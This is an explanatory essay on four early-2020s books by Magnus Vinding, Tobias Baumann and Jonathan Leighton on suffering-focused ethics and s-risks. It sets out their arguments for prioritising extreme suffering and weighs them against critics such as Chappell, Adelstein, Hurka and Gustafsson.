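# Books of the early 2020s that argue for preventing the worst possible futures

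## Which books are these, and what terms do they use?

Between 2020 and 2023, Magnus Vinding, Tobias Baumann and Jonathan Leighton published four books on preventing severe suffering. All three write in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. They hold that relieving the worst suffering matters more than adding to happiness, and they count the suffering of animals and of beings who may exist long after us, as well as that of people alive now. Two of the books contain most of the argument. Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) makes the moral case at length. Baumann's much shorter *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) discusses s-risks (short for "suffering risks"), which are risks of future suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond any so far.

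### The authors and their books

In 2020, Vinding and Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a non-profit research group whose top priority is avoiding worst-case futures. Vinding has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen and has written many essays on reducing suffering. Baumann, according to the center's *Team* page, worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and researched cooperative artificial intelligence at University College London. Because the two central books come from close colleagues, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

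Leighton trained as a molecular biologist at Harvard and Basel, studied the molecular basis of smell, and later founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering. Its staff press governments to give people in severe pain, such as patients with terminal cancer or cluster headaches, better access to medicines that work. Leighton (2023) is the only one of the three who published his book, *The Tango of Ethics*, with an established academic publisher.

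| Book | Author | Date | Publisher | Length | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Suffering-Focused Ethics: Defense and Implications* | Vinding | 2020 | Ratio Ethica, Copenhagen | about 280 pages before the bibliography | anyone willing to reconsider their moral priorities |
| *Reasoned Politics* | Vinding | February 2022 | the author | 421 pages as an e-book | general readers |
| *Avoiding the Worst: How to Prevent a Moral Catastrophe* | Baumann | October 2022 | the author | about 100 pages | longtermist effective altruists |
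| *The Tango of Ethics: Intuition, Rationality and the Prevention of Suffering* | Leighton | January 2023 | Imprint Academic | 240 pages | effective altruists above all |

Vinding and Baumann both offer their books as free PDFs. The audiobook of Baumann's book lasts two hours and forty minutes.

Vinding planned his 2020 book, which covers the moral foundations, as the first of three. The second, *Reasoned Politics* (Vinding, 2022), covers political institutions, and the third, *Compassionate Purpose*, which followed only in 2026, covers personal habits, motivation and how to keep going. In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding asks which policies would do most to relieve severe suffering among all sentient beings, meaning all beings capable of feeling. The first two of its five parts, about 20,000 words on political psychology and culture, presuppose no particular moral view beyond the ideal that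 people should base politics on values and evidence. Vinding also considers the policy chapters broadly compatible with moral views that value other things besides reducing suffering.

Before Baumann's book, the literature on its subject was scattered. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) gave an early account of how settling space might multiply suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor distinguished such risks from the risk of human extinction. Daniel (2017) introduced the idea to newcomers in *S-risks*, presented at an effective altruism conference in Boston, and Baumann (2017) wrote an introductory essay, one of several he put online before the book.

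In *New book on s-risks*, Baumann (2022) says he wrote the book because he felt that effective altruists somewhat neglected the prevention of s-risks and because there was no single, comprehensive introduction to the subject. He hoped a coherent one would strengthen interest and prompt further work.

### Suffering and the moral theories about it

Vinding uses the word "suffering" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Following the political scientist Jamie Mayerfeld, he defines it as an overall bad state of feeling at a given moment, and "happiness" as an overall good one. Someone near the end of a long run may have aching legs but feel exhilarated overall, and so be in pain without suffering in Vinding's sense. He thinks that people who blur this distinction underestimate suffering, because they picture a twinge inside a good experience instead of an experience that is bad overall.

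Extreme suffering is suffering so intense that the sufferer finds it unbearable and thinks nothing could make up for it. Vinding's strongest claims concern only this kind of suffering, so a reader can accept them without caring more than most people do about mild headaches or boredom.

"Suffering-focused ethics", a term that Vinding credits to Brian Tomasik, covers all moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Vinding values the term because people who disagree about moral theory may still want the same things done, and a shared label helps them find one another. He distinguishes the core claim of these views, that reducing suffering should be a foremost priority in practice, from stronger claims. One of these, which he also defends, is that we should minimise extreme suffering. This stronger claim implies the core claim but does not follow from it, so refuting the stronger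 claim does not refute the core claim.

Vinding argues most often against classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total happiness minus total suffering, counting the two equally. He used to hold this view. He writes that he then thought mostly about happiness and rejected suffering-focused arguments out of hand, mainly because he shied away from the question of how bad suffering can get.

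One of his examples shows where the two outlooks differ. Suppose a future population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 percent have extremely happy lives and the rest have lives full of extreme suffering. Those who suffer are one in a hundred million, which would be about eighty people in a world of today's size but is 10²⁴ people in this one. A classical utilitarian would almost certainly approve of creating this population because the total happiness is so much larger than the total suffering. Vinding doubts that anything could justify creating so much torment, however many others flourish.

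Negative utilitarianism is the best-known suffering-focused theory. Its adherents hold that we should minimise total suffering, and they give happiness either no independent weight or less weight than suffering. But not all suffering-focused views are utilitarian. For example, someone can think that reducing suffering comes first and also recognise duties not to kill and to respect other people's choices.

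Negative utilitarians also differ over what to minimise and why. Vinding's *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* sketches a version that minimises a list of objective bads, such as ill health, lack of autonomy and premature death, so an early death can count as a harm in itself. Leighton defends another version, called xNU+. He starts from a conflict within each of us between the intuitive human being who wants a meaningful life and the detached, rational agent who wants to prevent unbearable suffering. The "tango" in his title is the interplay between the two, which he tries to reconcile by placing each at a separate ethical level.

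### Numbers, odds and the far future

None of these moral views alone implies concern for distant centuries. To justify that concern, Baumann needs something like longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in judging what to do now. Rozas, in *Review of the book*, an academic review of *Avoiding the Worst*, identifies the two assumptions Baumann relies on. The first is impartiality about time, the view that when someone lives is as morally irrelevant as where they live or which species they belong to. The second is that far more individuals will probably live in the long-term future than live now or will live soon.

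Vinding cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the part of the universe open to us could sustain at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, which would take today's eight billion people more than 10²⁴ years to live. The estimate doesn't show whether the future will be good. Many longtermists conclude from it that the priority is for humanity to survive, so that those lives can take place. Baumann considers the same figures and asks how bad such a future could be, and whether anyone can do something about it in time.

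The remaining tool is expected value: the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability. Suppose a charity can afford one of two projects. The first is certain to spare 20 people a year of severe pain. The second has a 1 percent chance of sparing 5,000 people the same, and a 99 percent chance of achieving nothing. Counting each person spared as one unit, the sums are:

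- first project: 1 × 20 = 20
- second project: (0.01 × 5,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 50

A charity that chooses by expected value picks the second project, even though it has a 99% chance of failing. Baumann had already applied this reasoning in his 2017 essay, where he measured a risk's seriousness as its scope times its probability. By this measure, a risk of astronomical scope is serious even if its probability is modest.

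A person can accept some of these three commitments (to the priority of suffering, to the far future and to expected value) without accepting the others. Someone who accepts only the first might campaign for pain relief today, as Leighton's organisation does. Someone who accepts the first two might still refuse to spend scarce money on efforts that will probably fail. Even someone who rejects the first can have reason to fear s-risks, because Baumann, as Rozas reports, thinks any plausible moral view must include some concern for suffering.

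### How the two central books divide the work

Vinding spends most of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* on values. This first part has eight chapters and runs to about 170 pages. He begins with differences between happiness and suffering, then asks whether happiness is only the absence of suffering, and whether it is ever right to create happiness for some when this makes others suffer. Two chapters on extreme suffering follow, one of them addressed to moral realists, who believe there are objective truths about right and wrong. The part ends with further arguments, the biases that he thinks lead people to neglect suffering, and objections. He does not expect readers to accept every argument. The arguments have different starting points, so a reader persuaded by only a few may still agree that suffering deserves particular importance.

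The second part, about 90 pages long, is about practice. Vinding first cautions that we know very little about which actions will help most, and that people who want to reduce suffering should cooperate with those whose values differ from theirs. He then discusses options such as widening moral concern to include animals, spreading concern for suffering itself, and the "abolitionist project", a proposal to eliminate suffering through biotechnology. He also covers donations, research, and the care people should take of their own health and abilities so that they can keep helping over the long term. One of the ten chapters, nine pages long, covers s-risks.

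Baumann nearly reverses these proportions. He gives one of his eleven chapters to whether we should focus on reducing suffering, and the rest to s-risks. He does not defend some of his premises at all. In the introduction he states that suffering matters equally whoever experiences it, including nonhuman animals, and whenever it occurs, and he says he will assume readers broadly agree. When a commenter on the book's announcement mentioned needing no persuasion to care about animals, insects or machines, Baumann replied that this was the book's starting point and that arguments for it "can be found elsewhere".

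That choice fits the audience, because longtermist effective altruists already grant that future beings count, and many are used to reasoning about probabilities and large stakes. But they may doubt that the worst futures deserve more attention than extinction does, or that anyone can do much about them. Baumann orders the book accordingly. In the first two chapters, he explains how new technology could raise the stakes and what kinds of s-risk there might be. In the next four, he asks whether to focus on the long-term future, on suffering and on worst-case outcomes, and then considers the cognitive biases that may distort our answers.

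The last five chapters are practical. Baumann starts with risk factors, which are conditions that make many different bad outcomes more likely or worse without being bad outcomes themselves. He then covers moral advocacy, better politics and emerging technologies, and ends by asking how anyone can have a lasting effect.

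## Why should reducing suffering come before creating happiness?

Vinding opens his 2020 book with two choices about a hundred dollars. In the first, call it the bargain, a person receives the money and in return someone else endures an hour of the worst torture imaginable. In the other, the rescue, a person can give up a hundred dollars to prevent an hour of torture that will otherwise take place. Few people would defend accepting the bargain, but most of us judge someone who declines to pay for the rescue far less harshly. His argument that we should not runs as follows:

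1. Accepting a hundred dollars at the price of an hour of torture is indefensible.
2. Declining to pay for the rescue has practically the same outcome: someone is a hundred dollars richer, and someone else endures an hour of torture.
3. Whether we cause a harm or let it happen makes little moral difference.
4. So declining to pay is very hard to defend as well.

Many readers will dispute the third premise. Vinding replies that the hour is just as bad for the victim either way, and he attributes our leniency to "omission bias", the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful failures to act. He suspects we have this bias largely because other people punish harmful acts more than failures to act. He also rejects the explanation that a dollar matters more to someone who has fewer of them, because the bargain would then become acceptable to anyone who was a hundred dollars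 poorer, and it doesn't. In a footnote, he says a better explanation is probably the endowment effect, our habit of overvaluing what we already own, though he thinks this doesn't justify the reaction.

The bargain and the rescue differ in whether you act or fail to act, and in whether you gain money or keep what you have. We can vary these one at a time. Suppose someone offers you a hundred dollars not to make a free phone call that would stop the torture. You would only be failing to help, but taking the money looks about as bad as accepting the bargain. Or suppose you will lose a hundred dollars unless you press a button that starts the torture. You would only be protecting what you own, but pressing the button still looks indefensible. We are lenient only when someone lets a harm happen and preventing it would have meant losing something they had. So the difference between acting and failing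 to act explains part of our reaction, and the rest seems to concern how much morality can demand. A person can refuse any number of cruel bargains without getting poorer, but someone who pays for every possible rescue will soon have nothing left. That is a reason to limit how much we must give, but a poor reason to keep the first hundred dollars.

None of this yet shows that reducing suffering should come before creating happiness. The example weighs torture against money, and a classical utilitarian would also agree that we should pay.

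### Creating lives

The first argument that separates the two outlooks concerns lives that do not exist yet. According to the Asymmetry, we have strong moral reason not to create miserable lives but no strong moral reason to create happy ones. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized it: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, says most people, or at least most secular people in the West, accept the Asymmetry.

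Vinding defends the Asymmetry mainly by asking what follows if we reject it. If creating happy lives matters in the same way as relieving misery, then creating enough of them must matter more than helping those who suffer now. He borrows an example from Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino. One planet is empty, and another has 1,000 inhabitants, all miserable. You can fly to the empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to the inhabited one and give its people the means to live happily. Many of us would go to the inhabited planet. Someone who chose the empty one would in effect be telling the 1,000 that creating others was more important than helping them.

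The example shows that many people rank relieving suffering above creating new lives, even at odds of a thousand to one, but not that the million new lives would be worth nothing. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) offers a different explanation for such judgements: it is especially important to benefit people who are badly off. He compares helping Ann, whose life is barely worth living, with creating a new person, Ben, who would gain as much. He thinks we should clearly help Ann, but finds the answer much less clear if the existing person is already thriving.

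Gloor and Mannino's second comparison is harder to explain in this way. They think most people would rather see a thousand existing lives turn from happy to miserable than a million new miserable lives added to the world. We seem to care about misery in possible beings as much as in existing ones, but we don't seem to extend the same concern to possible happiness.

Some philosophers, such as David Benatar, draw much stronger conclusions. Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. From this asymmetry, he infers that coming into existence is always a harm. Vinding does not rely on that inference, and *Benatar and Beyond* (2023) defends the asymmetry but rejects the inference.

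Surveys give the Asymmetry some support, but it is unreliable. In *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, Vinding cites research by Caviola and colleagues, whose participants on average wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they judged a population better than none. When participants in a pilot study were asked about pushing a button to create a new world, the median answer was 100 to 1. One of the researchers warned in the comments that changes in wording that shouldn't matter could greatly affect the answers.

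### Happiness as the absence of suffering

In his second chapter, Vinding moves from creating new lives to what makes an experience better or worse. Epicurus held that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us, and Schopenhauer held that satisfaction is only release from a want. Some Buddhists hold similar views. Gloor's modern version, "tranquilism", counts an experience as bad to the degree that it contains a craving for things to be different. On this view, bliss, quiet contentment and dreamless sleep are equally good in themselves. We can reconstruct the argument from two premises: a state free of suffering and dissatisfaction contains no problem for whoever is in it, and an experience gets better only when a problem goes away. It follows that relieving suffering makes an experience better, but making a contented person ecstatic does not.

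Vinding distinguishes a pure from an impure form of the view, both of which give suffering absolute priority. On the pure form, every state without suffering has the same value. On the impure form, which he attributes to the philosophers David Pearce and Clark Wolf, some happy states are better than others, but any improvement for someone who suffers is worth more than any improvement for someone who doesn't. He suggests representing this by assigning ordinary negative numbers to states of suffering, and assigning happy states values above zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. Happy states can then differ in value, but always by less than any difference between states of suffering.

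The obvious objection is that people go to great lengths for pleasure and put up with pain to get it. Vinding replies that much of this striving may be an attempt to escape bad feelings. Visiting a friend ends our longing for company, and exercise prevents the bad feelings that come from going without it. He cites a psychological review which found that people have many more techniques for ending bad moods than for creating good ones. That is evidence that escape is common, but not that all pleasure-seeking is escape. The general claim is hard to test because it assumes dissatisfactions that people have stopped noticing. Vinding also asks who could tell a perfectly contented person that their state falls short. That's a fair question, but someone who has known both contentment and joy, and thinks joy is better, is also drawing on experience.

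Vinding has kept this view. In a 2024 introduction to suffering-focused ethics, he and the philosopher Simon Knutsson write that they find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, though they call the idea controversial and say their ethical views do not depend on it. They divide lives into flawed and flawless ones, and hold that no life can be better than flawless. They grant that gladness and excitement exist, but deny that these are a positive counterpart to suffering.

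### Happiness bought with other people's suffering

One can think happiness is good in itself and still object to creating it by making someone suffer. Vinding imagines broadcasting one person's torture so that billions can enjoy watching it. If enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, then the torture becomes a duty once enough people enjoy it, which seems utterly wrong.

To test whether torture for others' pleasure repels us because it is cruel or violates the victim's rights, Vinding changes its purpose, so that it prevents a whole crowd from suffering worse torture. Many people would find this easier to permit, although the victim still suffers and has not consented. In another version, he removes the sadism by supposing that whoever gains the pleasure knows nothing of the victim. The pleasure still seems a bad reason for the torture, and preventing worse torture a much better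 one. He concludes that it is wrong to create happiness for some if others must suffer for it.

Vinding argues that one person's joy cannot make up for another's pain. Someone can agree with this and still accept a painful year for the sake of their own later joy. Under Derek Parfit's "compensation principle", likewise, benefits to a person who is already well off cannot compensate for burdens on someone else. Parfit called this clearly true, but he also thought that good lives could compensate for some bad lives lived by others, and Vinding complains that Parfit never reconciled the two views. Vinding admits that his own claim becomes less compelling as the suffering gets milder, but he thinks it far from clear that other people's pleasure could justify even a pinprick that leaves someone feeling slightly bad overall.

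A ban on imposing suffering does not imply a duty to prioritize preventing it. A person can refuse to torture a stranger for a crowd's amusement and still spend money on concerts instead of pain relief. To derive the duty from the ban, Vinding needs the premise that letting suffering happen is nearly as bad as causing it, so the doubts about the hundred-dollar argument also apply here.

### Diminishing returns

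The argument in chapter 6 that matters most for the far future is that as a civilisation grows, preventing suffering becomes more important relative to adding happiness, even if the two matter equally in small amounts. This follows from two premises. Each addition of happiness, or of happy people, improves the world less than the one before, while each addition of extreme suffering makes the world worse by just as much as the one before. Vinding compares the first premise to the way a twentieth perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* adds less than the original did. Parfit found diminishing value at least more plausible for happiness than for suffering, and he insisted that another person's agony is always just as bad, however many others are in agony.

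A formula makes the effect visible, though Vinding gives none. Let the value of *n* happy lives be the square root of *n*, and let each miserable life count as one full unit of badness. One happy life then exactly balances one miserable life. Now take Vinding's future population, in which one person in a hundred million lives in extreme suffering, and try it at two sizes:

- With 8 billion people, the happy lives are worth about 89,000 and the 80 miserable lives cost 80, so the world is good on balance.
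- With 10³² people, the happy lives are worth 10¹⁶ and the miserable lives cost 10²⁴, so the world is terrible.

The proportion of sufferers is the same in both. A different curve would move the turning point, and if the total value of happiness has a ceiling, enough suffering would outweigh any amount of happiness.

The premise about happiness may not be true. A happy person's life is presumably worth as much to that person whether a thousand or a trillion others exist, and people are not copies of a painting. But Chappell, who rejects the Asymmetry, remarks in passing that adding people seems better the fewer there already are. As the numbers rose, participants in the Caviola surveys also cared less about enlarging a happy population and more about keeping an unhappy one small.

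### Extra weight or absolute priority

Vinding has many other arguments in these chapters, and they differ in how much they would establish if they succeeded.

| Argument | Premises | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Hardly anyone would accept ten years of the worst suffering for ten years of the greatest happiness; the most willing might accept one day | Extra weight, of 3,650 to 1 or more at the extremes |
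| Ease | One fall can cause lifelong pain, but no single event guarantees lifelong pleasure | Priority in practice, even for classical utilitarians |
| Knowledge | We agree more readily on which suffering to prevent than on which happiness to promote | Extra weight while we remain uncertain |
| Urgency | Suffering calls for relief, while an untroubled person's lack of greater happiness calls for nothing | Absolute priority, in Vinding's view |
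| The worst off | Helping people matters more the worse off they are, and those who suffer most are among the worst off | Extra weight |
| Reasonable rejection | Moral rules must be ones nobody could reasonably reject, and those who fare worst have the strongest complaints | Special priority for the worst suffering |
| Forbidden trades | Benefits to people with acceptable lives never justify causing, or failing to prevent, unbearable suffering | Absolute priority, but only over unbearable suffering |

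The urgency argument is the broadest, and Vinding concludes from it that reducing suffering should always come before increasing happiness. His examples support a narrower claim. We would send an ambulance to a person in agony before handing out pills that make happy people ecstatic. It is much less obvious that we should cure a mild low mood before handing out those pills, but his conclusion covers that case too.

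The argument from range has a different weakness, which is that it may depend on how our minds evolved. Evolution may have made our pains more intense than our pleasures because an animal loses more offspring through a deadly injury than it gains through a single mating. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises the worry that future minds need not share this imbalance, so their best pleasures might be as intense as the worst pains. Vinding answers in the book that equal intensity would not show equal value. He may be right, but then the argument has to rest on something other than range.

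He also argues that suffering already outweighs happiness in the world, mostly because of what animals endure. Humans kill more than 60 billion land animals a year, and predators killed 93 percent of one population of white-footed mice. Whether these figures show that suffering outweighs happiness depends on how much weight one gives to suffering.

Vinding's core practical claim requires only that suffering have special weight, and most of the views in the table give it at least that. The Asymmetry can also support the claim, because a great many beings may exist in the future, and the Asymmetry gives us strong reason to spare them misery but not to ensure that happy ones exist. Knutsson and Vinding also allow for "weak" suffering-focused views, which give happiness some moral importance but generally rank it below suffering.

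### The case for happiness

The best-developed opposition comes from philosophers who think that creating happy lives is good. Chappell argues that we deny this only because we fear it would oblige us to have children, when in fact an act can be good without being a duty. The global poor matter, for example, even though nobody has to give them everything they own. The enormous burdens of pregnancy and child-rearing are enough to explain why nobody has to have children, whereas a decent person gives up nothing by not creating a miserable child.

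To remove the burden, Chappell imagines that a colony of flourishing people will appear in an unreachable place unless you eat a particular apple. Surely you have good reason not to eat it. If so, the value of those possible lives gives you a reason, and the Asymmetry is false. Chappell accepts a weaker version, in which we have more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell’s “Rethinking the Asymmetry”*, Vinding asks whether the colonists ever suffer. If they grieve, fail and die as the luckiest people do now, one could argue for eating the apple, because that would prevent their suffering without depriving anyone. If they never suffer, he says, the example has little bearing on real decisions about having children. But an example without suffering can still refute a principle, and this one seriously challenges the strict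 Asymmetry. Vinding's better reply is that creating wonderful lives uses resources that could prevent terrible ones. He defends a "practical Asymmetry", according to which we are never justified in creating wonderful lives if that means failing to prevent extreme suffering. Chappell's example doesn't count against this principle because it involves no such trade-off.

Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, argues against the strict version by imagining two buttons. The creation button creates a happy person who will live 70 years and gives a stranger an extra year of life. The transfer button, available afterwards, takes back the stranger's year and lets the new person live to 90. Each seems worth pressing. The combined effect of pressing both is just to create a happy person who lives to 90, so a single button with that effect must be worth pressing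 too. Adelstein stipulates that the new person need never suffer, so Vinding's question about the colonists doesn't arise.

A defender of the Asymmetry could refuse to press the creation button because the stranger will end up with nothing. Adelstein thinks it is irrational to reject a good option because it leads to another good one. Someone who accepts the pure view of happiness as the absence of suffering could instead say that a life without suffering is already flawless, so twenty more happy years are no reason to press the transfer button. This reply depends on the pure view, which most people will find harder to believe than Adelstein's premises.

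Neutrality about creating happy lives also has awkward consequences. *Puzzles for Everyone*, an essay on population ethics, includes the objection that it makes the prospect of utopia no better than a barren rock. And if creating a slightly good life and creating an excellent one are each exactly as good as creating nobody, they must be as good as each other, which is hard to accept. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Do not go gentle* describes a way to avoid this conclusion, tentatively proposed by the philosopher John Broome: creating a happy life may be neither better than, worse than nor equal to creating none. The barren rock does not trouble Knutsson and Vinding, who see nothing wrong with empty space and no need to improve it.

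One reason these books give for putting suffering first is that failing to prevent severe suffering generally leaves a victim, while failing to create happiness does not. Pummer illustrates the first point in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. If you press a button that creates Zeke, who will suffer for 60 years and never be happy, there is a reason against doing so from Zeke's own point of view. If you decline to create a happy person, nobody is left with a complaint. Pummer once argued that it would be wrong not to create billions of happy people on Eden-like planets if doing so required no sacrifice, but he has since come to defend the Asymmetry.

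Other critics leave new lives aside and ask whether happiness can outweigh suffering at all. Thomas Hurka calls it absurd that a strict negative utilitarian must prefer an empty world to one where billions of people are ecstatic and one of them has a brief toothache. Johan Gustafsson compares two outcomes with the same population. In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who simply totals suffering must choose the torture. Vinding answers Gustafsson in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson*.

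Vinding replies that classical utilitarianism has worse implications in similar examples. Knutsson and Vinding add that nobody can simply create such worlds, and that a real attempt would carry grave risks and use resources that could relieve suffering. These replies are reasonable as points about policy, but they don't answer the toothache example. Hurka's and Gustafsson's cases are strong objections to giving every trivial pain absolute priority over every joy, but they don't count against the claim that suffering deserves extra weight, or that the very worst suffering is a special case.

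For someone deciding where to send a donation today, giving suffering moderately more weight than happiness may be enough, because misery is often cheaper to relieve than bliss is to create. A vast future can require far more weight. In Vinding's population of 10³², the happy outnumber the tormented by about a hundred million to one, so a person who gave suffering 3,650 times the weight of equally intense happiness would still approve of creating that population. To refuse, they would need a weight above a hundred million, sharply diminishing returns, or a reason to think that no amount of happiness can make up for such torment.

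## Can any amount of good outweigh extreme suffering?

In chapter 4 of his 2020 book, Vinding proposes a "principle of sympathy for intense suffering", which holds that we should put the interest in avoiding extreme suffering above everything else. The aim is then to minimise the number of moments that anyone spends in such a state. He defines extreme suffering as "unbearable", meaning that the sufferer cannot consent to it even by trying their hardest, and "unoutweighable", meaning that they judge, even if only for a moment, that nothing could make up for it.

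Vinding calls intense suffering "endurable" if the sufferer can still consent to it and "unendurable" if not. Nonhuman animals cannot make such judgements, so he counts their suffering as unendurable when it feels about as intense as suffering that people judge unendurable. Because outsiders can rarely tell how someone in agony judges their suffering, he wants us to estimate where unendurable suffering is likely and do what we expect will prevent the most of it.

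Vinding first asks why anyone would assume that good things can always outweigh suffering. He argues that nothing we know about the universe guarantees that some large enough joy could make up for any agony, though he grants that nothing guarantees the opposite either. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, an earlier version of the chapter, he adds that as far as he knows, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the founders of classical utilitarianism, never argued for this assumption. A modern utilitarian can reply that it follows from measuring happiness and suffering on a single scale, since any finite amount of suffering can be exceeded by a larger amount of happiness. The dispute is then about whether a single scale makes sense.

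We usually decide whether something good outweighs some suffering by asking the person concerned. If a climber thinks the view is worth sore legs, it is. But suppose someone in agony judges that nothing could outweigh it, while someone in ecstasy judges that theirs could outweigh any agony. They cannot both be right, so asking them does not settle the question. Vinding doubts that anyone has ever felt such ecstasy, but if the two judgements conflict, he proposes that we side with whoever is worst off.

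### From a roller coaster to real torment

Suppose two children can ride a roller coaster, but only together. One would love it and the other would find it very unpleasant, but both will be perfectly fine if they stay on the ground. Vinding thinks common sense favours staying on the ground, and arguably still does when many more children would love the ride. In the earlier version, he writes that a significant fraction of people would agree no matter how many children were eager to ride. He argues that if other children's fun cannot justify one child's bad ride, other people's ecstasy is even less able to justify agony.

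He has no survey to support the claim about numbers. Our reaction also comes partly from imagining a frightened child being forced into a seat, and partly from the stipulation that the eager children won't mind missing out, which he admits is rarely true of real children. When a town opens a fairground, some child is sure to have a miserable afternoon there, but hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to keep it shut. The step from bad rides to agony has a further gap, because agony surely deserves much more weight than a bad ride, but that weight could still have a limit.

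Vinding puts more trust in real cases, because he thinks people who are feeling well cannot imagine how bad suffering gets. He says that even his own borderline intense suffering always surprises him by how bad it is. Jean Améry, a member of the Belgian resistance, wrote that nothing he knew about torture had prepared him for the first blow from the Gestapo. The journalist Jacobo Timerman, whom Argentina's military regime tortured in the 1970s, concluded that he could not convey the pain to anyone else. Vinding also describes animals that predators eat alive, sometimes over several hours, and the million or so animals that American slaughterhouses boil to death every year.

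These cases are good evidence that most of us give extreme suffering too little weight. They are weaker evidence that its weight has no limit, because the descriptions could horrify us just as much if the weight were enormous but finite.

Vinding's most important case is Dax Cowart, a pilot who was 25 in 1973 when leaking propane exploded around him and his father. His father died, and Cowart lost much of his hands, eyes and ears and had severe burns over two thirds of his skin. He repeatedly asked to die, but doctors treated him against his will for 14 months, during which he tried several times to kill himself. Cowart later won a lawsuit against the oil company, earned a law degree, married and described himself as happy. He still wished he had died instead of being treated, and thought no happiness could compensate for the treatment. Vinding describes his own principle as essentially a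 refusal to say that Cowart, or anyone who judges as he did, is wrong.

Anyone who thinks that good things can outweigh extreme suffering must explain whose judgement that is. The sufferer disagrees, so it is most likely the judgement of people who enjoy the good things without enduring the suffering. Vinding considers it deeply unsympathetic to side with them. Doing so would also breach Parfit's compensation principle, which holds that benefits to one person cannot compensate for another person's burdens.

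### Whose judgement counts?

In 2021, a reviewer of Vinding's book proposed two counterexamples to its principle. A lover may be willing to endure agony for the person they love, and a soldier may care more about his comrades than about any suffering. Both seem to value something more than avoiding extreme suffering. The reviewer then replied on Vinding's behalf that once the agony began, both would want it to stop, whatever the consequences. The reviewer accepted this reply and found the principle convincing, but was still drawn to the idea that love could overcome anything.

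The reply settles less than the reviewer allowed, because none of a soldier's judgements before, during or after torture is clearly the best informed. When he volunteers, he can appreciate his comrades but doesn't know what the pain will be like. Under torture he knows the pain but is in no condition to judge anything else. He may betray his comrades and wish he had never met them, but we would not take this as his considered opinion of what they are worth. Afterwards he has known both, though his memory of the pain may have faded.

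Vinding treats the judgement made during the suffering as final, even if it lasts only a moment. Suppose a woman in labour finds the pain unbearable for one minute and thinks that nothing could make up for it. An hour later she is holding her child and disagrees. On Vinding's principle, preventing that minute mattered more than any good that came of it. Vinding says in a footnote that one may accept the principle only for trade-offs between different people, which might exempt her. But if her pain had benefited only strangers, her judgement in that minute would still have absolute authority, whatever she thought later.

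Cowart's case is stronger because he never changed his mind, even with a happy life to weigh against the pain. But someone else might go through the same treatment and be glad to have survived. Vinding himself appeals to reflection when he doubts that anyone in ecstasy would still believe, once it had passed, that it could outweigh all suffering. If people's later judgement matters there, it should presumably matter for sufferers too. A narrower principle than Vinding's, covering only suffering that people still consider unoutweighable on reflection, would be easier to defend. It would include Cowart's suffering and exclude the minute of labour.

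The timing of the judgement also affects the objection that Vinding considers the strongest at first sight, which is that the life of the person dearest to you is surely worth one episode of the worst suffering. To test this, he compares two outcomes. In one, this person lives on, but someone suffers unbearably. In the other, this person dies painlessly, and nobody suffers as a result. The first may seem acceptable while the sufferer is a stranger. Vinding thinks this is mere partiality, so he supposes that the person you love is also the one who suffers, and he then finds painless death clearly better. But many people, if asked today, would probably accept an hour of agony in return for forty more years of life. To choose death for them, we would have to overrule what they think now because of what they would think during that hour.

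### Is the badness of suffering a fact?

So far Vinding has asked readers to choose to sympathise with the worst off. In chapter 5 he argues, as a moral realist, that those who refuse are mistaken about a fact. He has two premises:

1. Suffering is bad in itself, and its badness gives us reason to prevent it.
2. The badness of extreme suffering outranks everything else.

It follows that the most important thing about any action is how far it minimises extreme suffering. Vinding says arguments can make these premises plausible but only direct experience can confirm them, just as nobody can know what red looks like without seeing it. He also says readers who reject moral realism can still accept his priorities.

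The first premise faces the old problem of getting from "is" to "ought". It seems we can never deduce how things ought to be from a description of how they are without adding a moral premise. Vinding thinks suffering bridges this gap. People who suffer feel directly that their suffering ought not to be happening, and he takes this quality to be as much a part of the experience as redness is part of seeing red. A complete description of the world would therefore include some facts about what ought not to be.

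Vinding compares people who deny this to someone who believes in lines but not in vectors, which are lines with a direction. The 2021 reviewer called this the strangest paragraph in the book. After exchanging emails with Vinding, the reviewer added an explanation that a world of plain facts is like a page of lines, with nothing to show which way to go, and that moral facts supply the direction. The reviewer still did not believe that moral "vectors" exist, but removed several paragraphs about the meaning of moral realism after concluding that they partly misrepresented Vinding. The comparison makes Vinding's position easier to grasp but gives no evidence for it, because a sceptic can agree that suffering includes a powerful urge to make it stop and still deny that this urge is a fact about what ought to be.

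The reviewer's main objection was that other feelings are compelling too. If a man pushes in front of you in a queue, you may feel an undeniable urge to hit him, but it doesn't follow that you ought to. Someone who has gone several nights without sleep may feel that the sleeplessness must end at any cost, and yet stay awake to guard his comrades or later be glad of the experience. Vinding could answer that this was not real suffering, but the reviewer thought this would make his claim true by definition, since nothing would then count as suffering unless it felt as though it ought not to occur.

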